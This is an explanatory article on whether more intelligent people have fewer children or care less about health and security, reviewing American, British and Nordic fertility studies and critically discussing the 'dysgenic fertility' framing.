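# Intelligence and values in humans: whether smarter people pursue health, security and reproduction less

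## What would it mean for smarter people to pursue evolutionary goals less?

Natural selection favoured ancestors who stayed healthy and safe long enough to have children and raise them. People today still want health, security and families, though some want them more than others do. Some writers argue that the smarter people are, the less they care about health, security and reproduction, which are called *evolutionary goals* here.

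A well-known version of this claim comes from Satoshi Kanazawa, an evolutionary psychologist at the London School of Economics. *The Evolution Of Intelligence* (2012), a blog post on The Dish, reproduces a passage in which he writes that intelligent people do well in almost every part of modern life "except for the most important things", such as finding a mate, raising a child and making friends. He thinks general intelligence evolved to deal with situations that were new to our ancestors, and so gives no advantage with familiar ones. His book *The Intelligence Paradox* has a chapter on why intelligent people drink and smoke more and another titled "Why Intelligent People Are the Ultimate Losers in Life", according to the contents listed by the bookseller Fishpond. The quoted passage is about how good intelligent people are at finding mates and raising children, which is easy to confuse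 with how much they care about doing so.

The claim that smarter people pursue evolutionary goals less is too vague to test as a whole, but researchers can test three narrower claims: that smarter people have fewer children, that they look after their health less, and that they care less about money and safety. The third claim includes money because it buys much of people's safety, such as sound housing and savings in case they lose a job. Any of the three could be true without the others. For example, someone may choose not to have children but still see a dentist regularly.

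The question also comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. If people's goals shift with intelligence, that looks at first sight like evidence against the thesis.

### How psychologists measure intelligence

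In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look very different. *General intelligence*, or *g*, is the name for what the tests have in common. The pattern is about as well established as anything in psychology. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes how John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 twentieth-century studies and found *g* in every one, including some by researchers who had denied that a general factor existed. It typically accounted for around 40% of the differences in people's performance. The rest comes from narrower abilities such as memory or speed, skills specific to a single test, and measurement error, which includes the effect of having a good or bad day.

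Nobody knows what produces the overlap between test scores. Soon after Spearman discovered it, Godfrey Thomson showed how the same pattern could arise without a single general ability, and the debate has never fully ended. This uncertainty matters less when comparing people, because two quite different batteries of tests rank them in much the same order.

An IQ score is an estimate of *g*. Test-makers set the scale so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. About two people in three score between 85 and 115, and about one in fifty scores above 130.

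Psychologists distinguish two broad abilities below *g*. *Fluid intelligence* is the ability to reason about new problems that existing knowledge will not solve. *Crystallized intelligence* is the knowledge and verbal skill built up through learning. Testers often measure fluid intelligence with abstract figures and crystallized intelligence with questions of fact (Scherrer, Breit and Preckel, 2024, *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*). In Raven's matrices, a test of fluid intelligence, the test-taker picks the shape that completes a pattern. Average fluid scores fall from young or middle adulthood onwards, while vocabulary and general knowledge hold fairly steady into old age.

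Large surveys rarely have time for a full IQ test. The US General Social Survey, for instance, asks people to pick a synonym for each of ten words. This is a fair indicator of *g*, but it relies on crystallized intelligence, and therefore on schooling. If people with larger vocabularies have fewer children, part of the reason may be that they were still in education when others were starting families.

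### Correlations, and what they leave out

Much of the evidence consists of correlations. A correlation, written *r*, is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures follow a straight-line relation. At 1 they rise together perfectly, at −1 one falls perfectly as the other rises, and at 0 they have no straight-line relation. The square of *r* is the share of variation that the two measures have in common. For example, Deary and colleagues report a correlation of between 0.6 and 0.7 between people's intelligence test scores at age 11 and at about 80, which is high for tests taken seven decades apart.

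Correlations between intelligence and how people live are usually small. In an invented example, a psychologist gives a thousand adults an IQ test and a questionnaire on how much they value safety, scored like an IQ test (average 100, standard deviation 15), and finds a correlation (*r*) of −0.1. Squaring this gives 0.01, so 1% of the variation in safety scores goes with IQ, and the rest goes with other things, such as temperament, age, upbringing or a recent burglary. The best guess for someone with an IQ of 130 would be a safety score of 97, against 100 for the average person. If you picked two of the thousand at random, the one with the higher IQ would value safety less about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. Smarter people in this group do value safety less on average, but knowing someone's IQ would barely help you predict how much that person values it.

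Small correlations can still matter across a large population. Deary and colleagues put the correlation between childhood test scores and later death from any cause at about 0.15 to 0.2, with smarter children living longer. Squaring those figures shows that intelligence shares only 2 to 4% of the variation in mortality. But Deary and colleagues also report that each additional 15 points of IQ typically goes with a 20 to 25% lower risk of death over the following decades. A difference of that size is little help to a doctor treating a single patient, but it amounts to a great many deaths across a whole country.

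A correlation between intelligence and an outcome such as lifespan doesn't show that intelligence caused the outcome. Smarter children tend to have better-off parents, for example, and the parents' money may explain some of what looks like an effect of the child's IQ. Researchers can deal with part of this problem through a *sibling comparison*, in which they check whether the higher-scoring of two sisters had fewer children, or lived longer. The sisters grew up with the same parents in the same sort of home, so nothing they shared can explain a difference between them. But factors they didn't share can still distort the result. If a childhood illness lowered one sister's test score and also shortened her life, the comparison will wrongly attribute the other's longer life to intelligence.

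Geneticists approach the same question with a *polygenic score*, which adds up many small genetic differences, each weighted by how strongly it goes with a trait in a large sample. The score predicts the trait statistically, but it does not show that the variants in it cause anything, even though people's DNA comes before their schooling and income. One reason, Deary and colleagues explain, is that parents' genes, including those the child never inherited, can affect a child through the upbringing the parents provide. A child's score therefore reflects the home as well as the child.

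Another problem is *range restriction*, which occurs when a sample covers only part of the possible range. A study of university students leaves out most people with low test scores, so a correlation that is clear in the general population can shrink or disappear among the students. The opposite mistake is to extend a trend from the middle of the range past the end of the data, where it may flatten out or reverse. Even the full human range can look narrow, depending on the comparison. Bostrom describes human minds as "a small and fairly tight cluster" among all possible minds. That is acceptable for research about humans, but even a sample of millions of people is badly restricted for research about minds in general.

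### Drives and reproductive fitness

The phrase "evolutionary goals" is convenient shorthand, since selection has no goals. Some ancestors had traits that led them to leave more descendants than others did, and the genes behind those traits became more common. Biologists measure success in this process by *reproductive fitness*, the number of copies of its genes an organism passes on through its own offspring and those of its relatives.

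Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, trace much confusion to treating the products of evolution like the process itself. Evolution looks as if it aims at fitness, and some animals do have aims, so people conclude that animals aim at fitness. But selection builds mechanisms that worked under ancestral conditions, without providing for later ones.

One of their examples is the Israeli kibbutz. People seem to lose sexual interest in anyone they lived closely with in the first years of life. Among our ancestors those companions were usually brothers and sisters, so the mechanism prevented inbreeding. Kibbutz communities raised unrelated children together in small groups from infancy, and as adults these children showed little interest in one another as partners, although they had no biological reason to avoid each other. Growing up together triggered the mechanism regardless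 of its effect on fitness.

The anthropologist Donald Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, goes further and denies that a brain could have a general urge to maximise fitness. Such an urge would be like a chess program whose only rule was "win", which is no help in choosing a move. A workable mind needs more specific desires, and Symons lists some that people recognise in themselves, including sensual pleasure, status, self-esteem, and getting and keeping a sexual partner. Hunger and attachment to one's own children also belong on such a list. In the past, each of these drives tended to lead to surviving offspring, but none of them is a desire to produce offspring.

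In a new environment, evolved drives can lead people away from health and reproduction. Symons cites a study of the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, whom outsiders had recently introduced to tobacco and cannabis. About half of the men smoked. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two, and walk home the same day with enough to last twelve hours. The habit ruined their health and kept them poor, and poorer men had less success in finding wives. The men were working hard for a reward that undermined the health and reproductive success selection had favoured in their ancestors.

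Contraception is the most important case. Kanazawa (2005), in *An Empirical Test of a Possible Solution*, points out that our ancestors had no effective contraception other than abstinence, so a man who had more sex with more women was bound to have more children. Selection could therefore work through the desire for sex, without a separate desire for large families. He cites Canadian and American data in which richer men have more sex and more partners than poorer men, but no more children, and if anything fewer. A person can now satisfy the evolved desires for food, status, sex and love, and even raise an adopted child, without having biological children.

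Hardly anyone, smart or not, behaves like a fitness maximiser. *A lot of people want kids*, a web essay from If Anyone Builds It, notes that sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors, whereas people trying to spread their genes as widely as possible would pay the banks. Symons similarly observes that ordinary couples in industrial countries choose to have far fewer children than they know they could, since they can see couples no richer than themselves who have many more. So if smarter people have fewer children than average, they are doing to a greater degree what nearly everyone already does.

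Kanazawa is inconsistent about whether reproduction is itself the goal. In a footnote to the 2005 paper, he distinguishes fertility, which is observable behaviour, from the preferences and desires that evolution left in the brain. He says that evolutionary psychology is about the preferences and, strictly speaking, makes no prediction about which social classes have more children. But his later book has a section headed "Reproduction Is the Ultimate Goal of All Living Organisms", and the "ultimate losers" of the chapter title are losers only by that standard. The footnote seems to me the better guide, and it implies that childless professors have not failed at anything they were trying to do.

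### Wanting, doing and obtaining

"Pursuing a goal less" can mean at least four things. A person may want something less for its own sake (what philosophers call a *final goal*), want it less as a means to something else (an *instrumental goal*), do less to get it, or end up with less of it.

People can want the same thing both for itself and as a means to something else. Bostrom gives the example of survival. Most people seem to value staying alive for itself, but even an agent that didn't would usually have a reason to survive, because most plans go better if the planner is there to carry them out. Nearly everyone wants money as a means to other things. If a woman turns down a better-paid job, her decision doesn't show whether she cares less than her colleagues about comfort and safety or cares just as much and already has enough of both.

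The gap between wanting something and getting it is even wider. Suppose two men of sixty, Martin and Paul, value their health equally and above almost everything else. Both have an irregular heartbeat, and their doctor gives them the same blood thinner, with written instructions to avoid certain common painkillers. Martin understands the warning and throws out the painkillers he has at home. Paul reads it too, but doesn't realise that the brand he takes for his bad knee is one of them, and he dies of internal bleeding at sixty-three. Martin lives to eighty-five. A researcher who had only their IQ scores and dates of death would see that Martin, the smarter man, lived longer, and might conclude that he cared more about his health, when in fact both men cared equally and Martin was better at protecting it.

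The number of children people have can also be a misleading measure of how much they want a family. Suppose two women each want two children, but one uses contraception more reliably, so she has two and the other has four. Judging by family size, the woman who had the number she wanted would seem less interested in a family.

Different kinds of data therefore answer different questions:

| | What people want | What they do | What they obtain |
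|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Number of children they hope for | Using contraception, trying for a baby | Completed fertility (children born by the end of the childbearing years) |
| Health | How much they say health matters | Smoking, exercise, following treatment | Illness, age at death |
| Security | How much they say money and safety matter | Saving, insuring, taking risks | Income, wealth, accidents |

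The left-hand column comes closest to the claim that smarter people care less about these goals. It is also the hardest to fill in, because researchers mostly have to rely on *stated values*, meaning what people say matters to them.

Kanazawa's 2005 study shows why it is useful, but difficult, to distinguish what people want from what they obtain. In the General Social Survey, Americans who described themselves as lower class had more children than those who called themselves working, middle or upper class. But when about 2,600 respondents were asked for the ideal number of children in a family, their answers differed little by class. Taken at face value, this suggests that people in different classes want similar numbers of children, even though they have different numbers. However, the question was about families in general, and a person can think three is ideal and want none. Class is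 also a loose proxy for intelligence, with a correlation of only 0.24 between class and vocabulary score in these data. In the same analysis, each extra year of schooling was associated with an ideal family smaller by about 0.03 of a child, or roughly an eighth of a child over four years of university. This difference is small, but it concerns what people want, so the study leaves open whether smarter people want smaller families.

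## Do smarter people have fewer children?

For about a century, researchers have compared people's test scores with the number of children they have, mostly in the United States. In most of these studies, people with higher scores had slightly fewer children, and the gap was larger among women. Sweden and Norway have far more complete records, but only for men. In those records, the men with the lowest scores had the fewest children.

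### A small gap in mostly American data

Reeve, Heeney and Woodley of Menie (2018), in *A systematic review of the state of literature*, reviewed the studies available by late 2016. They started with 737 articles and ended with 17 datasets that contained both a person's intelligence test score and number of biological children. Twelve of the datasets are American, two are British, two are East Asian and one is from the Caribbean island of Dominica. They excluded fifteen articles, mostly from the early twentieth century, that used children's test scores as a stand-in for their parents' intelligence, because such studies miss everyone who is childless.

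Across the 17 datasets, the correlation between test score and number of children was −0.11. The 95% confidence interval, meaning the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from −0.13 to −0.08. The correlation was −0.13 for women and −0.06 for men.

A correlation of −0.11 means that people whose IQ is one standard deviation (15 points) higher have, on average, 0.11 standard deviations fewer children. If the standard deviation for number of children is 1.4, that is about 0.15 fewer children per person. A hundred people with an IQ of 115 would then have about 15 fewer children in total than a hundred people with an IQ of 100. IQ is associated with only about 1% of the variation in family size.

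The results also differ widely between datasets, and Reeve and colleagues calculate that very little of this variation is due to chance. The correlation of −0.11 is therefore an average across many times and places, and there is no reason to expect the same figure everywhere. Over four-fifths of the people in the review come from a single American dataset, Project Talent. The averaging method prevents it from dominating the result, but its participants were under 35 on average when researchers counted their children, which is too early to know how many they would eventually have.

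### Counting children too early

If people with higher intelligence scores tend to have children later, a survey that counts children too early makes this delay look like a smaller family. Suppose Anna has children at 22 and 25, while Beth spends longer at university and has hers at 32 and 35. A survey taken when each woman is 30 would record two children for Anna and none for Beth, but a survey at 45 would find no difference.

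Smarter people start having children later, often by many years. Díaz Casanueva reports in *The Effect of Cognitive Skills on Fertility Timing* that 69% of American women in the lowest quarter for cognitive ability had their first child before age 22, compared with 22% in the highest quarter.

In the review by Reeve and colleagues, the negative correlation between intelligence and number of children was weaker in older samples. In datasets with an average age under 35, the correlation was −0.17 for women and −0.15 for men. Where the average age was at least 45, it was −0.12 for women and −0.03 for men. The interval for the older men ran from −0.09 to 0.03, so their correlation cannot be distinguished from zero.

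In a sample with an average age of 45, many people are younger than that and may not have finished having children. When the cut-off was raised to an average of 50, the correlation was −0.14 for women and −0.07 for men, and the men's figure was no longer compatible with zero. But only five datasets met this stricter standard, so for men the review supports a correlation between zero and about −0.1. The correlation for women hardly depends on the cut-off, so delay explains much less of it.

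Kolk and Barclay (2019), in *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967*, found that fathers in the group scoring lowest on cognitive ability had their first child at 27.6 on average, and fathers in the highest-scoring group at 31. Early in adulthood the low scorers had twice as many children as the highest scorers. By 45 the high scorers had more, so counting children only up to age 30 would have reversed the direction of the relationship.

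### Swedish and Norwegian men

For most of the twentieth century, Swedish law required young men to attend a day or two of tests before military service. The tests covered logical, spatial, verbal and technical ability, and the army reported the results on a nine-point scale. Kolk and Barclay linked these scores to official birth records for 779,146 men and could follow nearly all of them to at least age 50. Their data include men a survey would probably miss, such as those living in institutions.

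The men had 1.80 children on average. Those in the lowest-scoring group, with IQs below 76, had 1.41, while every group above the middle of the scale had between 1.87 and 1.89. The number of children rose with IQ up to about the average and then stayed almost level. About 2% of the men turned up but did not take the test, probably because of disabilities that ruled out military service, and they averaged only one child.

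Kolk and Barclay then compared full brothers. Relative to brothers with average scores, men in the lowest group had 0.56 fewer children and men in the highest group, with IQs above 126, had 0.09 more. (The second figure comes from the published abstract; the conclusion of the accepted manuscript gives 0.14.) In a straight-line fit through all the groups, 15 extra IQ points go with about 0.07 more children among Swedish men in general and 0.15 more when brothers are compared. The figure for brothers is as large as the gap calculated from the review, but in the opposite direction.

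The positive link is stronger between brothers, probably because some families both raise higher-scoring sons and favour smaller families, which partly hides the link when researchers compare men from different homes. Comparing brothers removes that influence, but not the effect of one brother's poor health. Kolk and Barclay point out that men in poor health are probably overrepresented among the lowest scorers, so poor health may explain much of the deficit of 0.56 children.

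The lowest-scoring men had fewer children mostly because more of them never became fathers. One man in five was childless across the whole Swedish sample, and the rate in the lowest group was roughly twice that of men with average scores. But low scorers were also overrepresented among men with five or more children. An invented example shows how both can be true. Of ten low-scoring men, four have no children and the other six have fifteen between them. Of ten high-scoring men, two have no children and the other eight have eighteen between them. The low-scoring fathers average 2.5 children and the high-scoring fathers 2.25, yet the low-scoring men as a group have fewer children. A study of these fathers alone would find that smarter men have fewer children, even though they have more when childless men are counted.

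Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023), in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability across 32 birth cohorts*, found the same pattern in Norway. They studied 953,692 men born between 1950 and 1981, using military tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and abstract figures. Men with high scores had their first child later but ended up with more children, again mainly because childlessness was common among the lowest scorers. Among men with one child, higher scorers were more likely to have a second, but among men with two or more, low scorers were more likely to have another.

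Bratsberg and Rogeberg summarise the overall link by comparing the men's mean score with a mean that counts each man once for every child he has, so a father of three counts three times and a childless man doesn't count. For men born between 1950 and 1971, whom the registers cover to age 50, the second mean is higher by the equivalent of about 0.5 IQ points. Multiplying this difference by the average number of children (1.93) and dividing by the variance of IQ (15 squared, or 225) gives about 0.004 more children per IQ point, or about 0.06 more per 15 points, which is close to the Swedish figure.

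The positive link between Norwegian men's scores and their number of children also showed no long-term trend, even though family life changed a great deal. Between the oldest and youngest men in the study, the average number of children at age 40 fell from 1.9 to 1.5, fathers became about three years older, and the rate of childlessness almost doubled.

The Swedish army also had a psychologist interview each man and rate qualities such as social maturity, perseverance and emotional stability. *Skills, education and fertility and the confounding impact of family background* (Kramarz, Nordström Skans and Rosenqvist, 2019) analyses both ratings together for about a million men. Among men with the same interview rating, each extra standard deviation on the cognitive test went with 0.02 fewer children. Among men with the same cognitive score, each extra standard deviation on the interview rating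 went with 0.17 more. This suggests that smarter Swedish men have slightly more children partly because they also tend to be more sociable and stable. Within pairs of twin brothers, however, each extra standard deviation on the cognitive test went with 0.09 more children, and each extra standard deviation on the interview rating went with 0.13 more.

### The missing data on women

The Nordic military registers are least helpful for studying women, among whom the American gap is clearest. Sweden conscripted only men, and Norwegian women rarely volunteered in the years that Bratsberg and Rogeberg studied. Researchers who want large, complete samples of women therefore need a source other than military tests.

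Kramarz and colleagues compared the average school grades of 201,634 Swedish women at about 16 with the number of children they had at 45. The women were born between 1969 and 1972. Each extra standard deviation in grades went with 0.06 fewer children and a first child about two years later. Women with higher grades were also slightly less likely to have any children. Grades are an imperfect substitute for an intelligence test because they also reflect effort and behaviour. But among Swedish men, for whom the researchers could check, grades correlated much more strongly with cognitive scores than with interview ratings. They also estimated women's cognitive scores from their brothers' scores, and again found that women with higher estimated scores had fewer children.

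Among twin sisters, the gap in grades made no visible difference to the number of children. But the twin sample had only 2,110 women, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.15 fewer children to 0.16 more. The paper reports a similar move towards a positive link in a larger sample of sisters born within three years of each other. It also has much more data on years of schooling, which are less closely related to intelligence than grades are. Each extra year of schooling went with 0.04 fewer children among Swedish women in general and 0.01 fewer between twins. Much of the gap among Swedish women therefore seems to come from differences between families.

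In American data, the link between higher intelligence and having fewer children is stronger among women than among men. Kanazawa analyzed General Social Survey data from 2004 to 2014 for Reeve and colleagues, who report that among people aged 45 or over, the correlation between vocabulary score and number of children was −0.20 for women and −0.08 for men. They also describe his study of a British group at age 47, in which higher intelligence was associated with a higher chance of being childless among women but not among men.

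Newer register studies of women often group them by education. For example, *Childlessness trends at different ages by educational attainment for men and women in Finland* (Jalovaara and Miettinen, 2025) tracked childlessness in the whole Finnish population from 1987 to 2022, without test scores. Such studies help show how family life is changing, but a degree reflects money, opportunity and ambition as well as ability.

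### How the findings fit together

The table puts the main results on a common scale. The figures from the review assume the same standard deviation of 1.4 children as before.

| Group | Source | Children per 15 extra IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Women, average age at least 45, mostly American | Reeve and colleagues | 0.17 fewer |
| Men, average age at least 45, mostly American | Reeve and colleagues | 0.04 fewer (could be zero) |
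| Swedish women born 1969–1972 | Kramarz and colleagues | 0.06 fewer (per standard deviation of grades) |
| Swedish men born 1951–1967 | Kolk and Barclay | 0.07 more |
| The same Swedish men, compared with their brothers | Kolk and Barclay | 0.15 more |
| Norwegian men born 1950–1971 | Bratsberg and Rogeberg | 0.06 more |

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when you separate men from women. In both the American and the Swedish data, the link between high scores and having fewer children is stronger for women than for men. The Nordic findings are about men, for whom the link is weak in the American data.

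The link also varies by country. The gap among Swedish women is only about a third as large as the one in the review, and more intelligent Swedish men tend to have more children. In the two British datasets, the correlation was −0.05 and compatible with zero. The Nordic countries also differ from each other. Bratsberg and Rogeberg cite a study from Iceland in which people with more of the genetic variants associated with longer education had fewer children.

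It is less clear whether the link has changed over time. Reeve and colleagues found that more recent datasets tended to have stronger negative correlations, but this trend weakened considerably when they removed one unusual sample of men from 1932. It also rests on few datasets, which differ in their participants' ages. They cite Chinese research in which the gap had narrowed, and the Norwegian link was stable. Kolk and Barclay suggest a longer cycle in which high-status people adopted small families first and others followed later, so the negative link faded in countries such as Sweden. *Parenting skills and selection into fatherhood*, a working paper, likewise concludes that social change has altered which traits lead men to become fathers.

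Some of the difference may also arise because surveys and school samples tend to leave out people with very low scores, a problem called range restriction. In Scandinavia, men with very low scores are often childless, so removing the lowest-scoring groups from the Swedish data would eliminate most of the positive link. The link wouldn't turn negative, however, so range restriction can't explain the whole American gap, especially among women.

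The claim that smarter people have fewer children is therefore fairly well supported for women, weakly supported for American men and wrong for Swedish and Norwegian men. This is evidence against the idea that intelligence in itself turns people away from reproduction. If it did, you would expect the number of children to fall as scores rose in both sexes, and to keep falling towards the top of the scale. Among Swedish men, the number is almost level from an IQ of 100 upwards. However, the highest group on the military scale includes everyone with an IQ of 126 or above, so we can learn little from these data about exceptionally intelligent men. Intelligence could still lead people to have fewer children in some circumstances, for instance where motherhood harms a woman's career.

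### The dispute over "dysgenic fertility"

Much of this research uses the term *dysgenic fertility*, which comes from eugenics, the movement to "improve" populations by influencing who has children. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in the nineteenth century, and his followers thought of high intelligence as a mark of superior people. They called fertility "dysgenic", the opposite of eugenic, if people with traits they considered undesirable had more children than others. Eugenic ideas led to laws that allowed people to be sterilised without their consent, and to mass murder under the Nazis.

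Bratsberg and Rogeberg presented their Norwegian results as a test of whether fertility was dysgenic, and concluded that among men it was not. Sear and Townsend (2023) published a comment in the same journal, *'Dysgenic fertility' is an ideological, not a scientific, concept*. They objected that Bratsberg and Rogeberg had adopted the eugenicists' framing without criticising it, though they did not object to the publication of the findings, which contradict what eugenicists usually claim. They argued that the term "dysgenic" assumes that high cognitive ability is desirable, that society would suffer if selection favoured lower ability, and that test scores measure a single ability determined by genes.

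The first two assumptions are value judgements, and a count of children can't support them. Calling one result "dysgenic" adds the claim that it would be bad. The third assumption is partly factual, and the criticism is only partly fair to Bratsberg and Rogeberg, who had warned readers not to treat their summary figure as an estimate of how IQ changes between generations, because that change also depends on women's fertility and on how heritable ability is.

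Sear and Townsend also draw attention to Michael Woodley of Menie, the senior author of the 2018 review. He attended the London Conferences on Intelligence, where speakers discussed eugenic themes. The conferences took place at University College London between 2014 and 2017, in breach of the university's rules. He has published several works on dysgenic fertility, and the man who carried out a deadly attack in Buffalo in 2022 cited Woodley's research in a manifesto.

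In their review, Reeve and colleagues openly warn that a continuing decline in intelligence could lead to economic stagnation and civil instability, and they recommend more education about family planning. Three of their 17 datasets come from earlier papers by Reeve or Woodley of Menie. This is a reason to check the work, but it doesn't make the correlation of −0.11 wrong. Reeve and colleagues posted their coded data publicly, and Kramarz and colleagues, using different records, found a gap in the same direction among Swedish women.

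The predictions of decline are more doubtful than the correlation. Reeve and colleagues argue that the correlation understates the expected decline, because less intelligent people have children younger and so fit more generations into a century. Kolk and Barclay reply that having children younger has this effect only in a growing population. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people both have 1.6 children per couple, so each generation is 80% as large as the one before. After 120 years, a group that has its children at 24 has gone through five generations and shrunk to about 330 people, while a group that has them at 30 has gone through four and shrunk to about 410.

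## Do smarter people want fewer children, or does something else explain the difference?

Having fewer children reflects different values only if people wanted fewer. The gap is modest. Among mostly American women, each additional 15 IQ points is associated with about 0.17 fewer children, and among men there is little or no difference. Longer schooling, higher pay, more reliable contraception or a later start could each produce a gap of that size even if everyone wanted the same number of children.

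### What people say they want

The most direct evidence comes from the National Child Development Study, which has followed people born in Great Britain in one week of March 1958. They took eleven ability tests between ages 7 and 16. At 23 they said whether they intended to have any children, and at 47 whether they had had any. In *Intelligence and childlessness*, Kanazawa (2014) compared these answers with the test scores.

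Women who intended to stay childless had an average childhood IQ of 105.5, compared with 99.9 for the other women. For men, the averages were 104.4 and 100.0. Kanazawa reports odds, meaning the chance that someone intends to have children divided by the chance that they don't. For each 15 extra IQ points, the odds were 35% lower among women and 27% lower among men. A change in odds can sound larger than the corresponding change in percentages, so the table gives the approximate percentages that his equations imply.

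| | IQ of 100 | IQ of 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Women who intended at 23 to have no children | 10% | 15% |
| Women who had no children at 47 | 15% | 20% |
| Men who intended at 23 to have no children | 10% | 14% |
| Men who had no children at 47 | 21% | 20% |

More intelligent young people of both sexes were more likely to say that they would stay childless, but by age 47 only the women were more likely to have done so.

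Education explained little of the difference in intentions. When Kanazawa also took account of earnings, churchgoing and family background, the odds were 22% lower per 15 points for women, which is on the border of statistical significance, and 10% lower for men, which could easily be chance. But he had all this information for fewer than half of the people, and a smaller sample makes any real difference harder to detect.

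A woman may also want a child but not intend to have one, because she expects it to end her career. The same data contain a hint of this. Women who earned more at 23 were less likely to intend to have children, while men who earned more were more likely to. If high earners simply cared less about children, you would expect the same pattern in both sexes.

Surveys show less difference by education in how many children people want. *Educational differences in fertility desires, intentions and behaviour* (Berrington and Pattaro, 2014) used the same 1958 cohort and found no clear link between education and intended family size in young adulthood. *Unmet Fertility Expectations, Education, and Fertility Postponement among U.S. Women* (Martin and Musick, 2010) compared the number of children that young women expected in 1982 with the number they had by 2006. Expectations hardly differed by education.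 About 42% of the women had fewer children than they had expected, and 23% had more.

These results are compatible with Kanazawa's, because education is only a rough guide to intelligence and a small group may barely change an average. If five more women in every hundred want no children and the rest want two, the average falls by a tenth of a child, which a survey could easily miss.

People also change their minds, so an answer given at 23 is a weak guide to what someone will want ten years later. The Centre for Population Change's *Factors facilitating fertility recuperation* reports that between a quarter and a third of childless people in their early thirties were unsure whether they would have children, and that among the women, those with degrees seemed the least sure.

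Personality may play a part too. *People with high openness to experience tend to have fewer children* (Dolan, 2026) describes an online survey of 1,024 people by Aleksandra Milić and Janko Međedović. More curious and imaginative people gave fewer reasons for becoming parents, but no more reasons against it. Such people also tend to score higher on intelligence tests, so these traits could help explain why smarter people might want children less. But Milić and Međedović didn't measure intelligence, and many of their participants, who were 32 on average, were likely to have children later.

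### Unwilling, or just later?

In *Able But Unwilling*, Yong and Kanazawa (2025) argue that intelligent people are physically ready to reproduce early but prefer not to. They used data from the 1958 British cohort and Add Health, an American survey that began with 20,745 school pupils in 1994–95.

In both countries, brighter children reached puberty slightly earlier. British girls with IQs above 125 had their first period at 12.6 on average, compared with 13.2 for girls with IQs below 75. Yet the brightest women had their first child later, at 27.9 on average, compared with 21.5 for the lowest scorers. For British men, the averages were 28.5 and 24.4. These averages leave out anyone still childless at 33, so they probably understate how long the brightest people waited. At 29, the brightest American women had 0.43 children on average and the lowest scorers had 1.50.

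The finding about puberty adds little to the case that bright people are "unwilling" to have children. Nobody chooses when to start puberty, and starting it seven months earlier makes no obvious difference to whether a woman can have a baby at 25. The data do show that bright people wait longer, which may be because they don't want children, because they want them later, or for some other reason.

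If smarter people are only delaying having children, the gap in family size should close as they get older. Yong and Kanazawa counted children up to age 33 in Britain and 29 in America, which is too early to tell. Researchers surveyed 12,300 of the American participants again at an average age of 38, but the paper doesn't use a count of children from that round. In Britain, the correlation between IQ and number of children weakened between ages 23 and 33, from −0.34 to −0.20 for women and from −0.21 to −0.09 for men. This fits delay, but a correlation can also weaken because family sizes vary more at 33 than at 23.

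The results at 47 are more useful because they come from the same British cohort. By that age, brighter men were as likely as others to be fathers, which suggests they had delayed having children rather than decided against it. Brighter women were still more likely to be childless. This could mean they never wanted children, but women who wait can also end up childless against their wishes, because they have fewer years left to find a partner and conceive. Berrington and Pattaro found that by 46, the more educated members of this cohort were less likely to have had the children they intended, especially the women. Some of the childless women in Kanazawa's study may therefore have been willing to have children for years.

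### Schooling and pay

Smarter people usually stay in education longer, and it is hard to raise a baby while studying. In *The reproduction of intelligence*, Meisenberg (2010) tried to measure how much this and other factors matter. He used the NLSY79, an American survey whose participants took ability tests in 1980, when they were 15 to 23, and reported in 2004, when they were 39 to 47, how many children they had.

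Meisenberg used a path model, which divides the link between IQ and family size into routes. One route runs through education. Among white women, an extra standard deviation of IQ went with 0.64 standard deviations more education, and an extra standard deviation of education went with 0.10 standard deviations fewer children. Multiplying the two gives about −0.07 for this route. Other routes run through income, years of marriage, churchgoing and attitudes to gender roles. Any link these routes don't account for is called "direct". The table gives the indirect and direct parts, in standard deviations of family size per standard deviation of IQ.

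| Group | Through the measured routes | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| White women | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| White men | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Black women | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| Black men | −0.06 | −0.01 |

The measured routes explain about four-fifths of the link among white women and three-quarters among Black women. Education is the most important route. Among white men, the link is much smaller, and most of it remains unexplained.

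Some historical evidence suggests that schooling affects family size separately from the traits that lead people to stay in school. Among white Americans born between 1919 and 1955, the link between longer education and smaller families grew stronger over time. In *The Bell Curve Revisited*, Conley and Domingue (2016) found little sign of a similar increase in the link between family size and a polygenic score for education, which predicts from people's DNA how long they will stay in school. This suggests a change in how education fitted with family life, rather than in the kind of person who wanted children.

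Pay is another possible reason. Suppose each child keeps a mother out of paid work for two years of a forty-year career. Carla earns £20,000 a year, so a child costs her £40,000 in lost pay. Dina earns £60,000, so a child costs her £120,000. The higher price gives Dina a reason to have fewer children and spend more time at work, which economists call the *substitution effect*. But Dina can also earn £2.4 million over her career, compared with Carla's £800,000, so she can afford more of everything, including children, which economists call the *income effect*.

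In this example, a child costs each woman 5% of what she could earn in her lifetime. If losing 5% matters equally to both, the two effects cancel out and they have the same number of children. If it matters more to Dina, she has fewer, even though she likes children as much as Carla. But a father who takes no time off work loses no pay, so a higher salary mostly makes children easier to afford. This would explain why high pay at 23 went with opposite intentions in British men and women, and why better-paid men in Sweden have more children.

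Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, tested this theory with genetic data. They calculated polygenic scores for 33 traits, including education, body weight and the risk of some illnesses, for 409,629 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They compared these scores with family size among participants old enough to have finished having children. People whose scores predicted higher earnings, more education and better health tended to have fewer children. After the researchers corrected for the kind of people who volunteer for UK Biobank, 23 of the 33 scores had a clear link with family size.

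The links were several times stronger among people with low incomes than among those with high incomes, and they were also stronger among people who weren't living with a partner. The economic theory can account for both patterns. The substitution effect tends to be larger than the income effect at low incomes, but the income effect tends to become about as large at higher ones. Someone raising a child alone also has to give up more working time.

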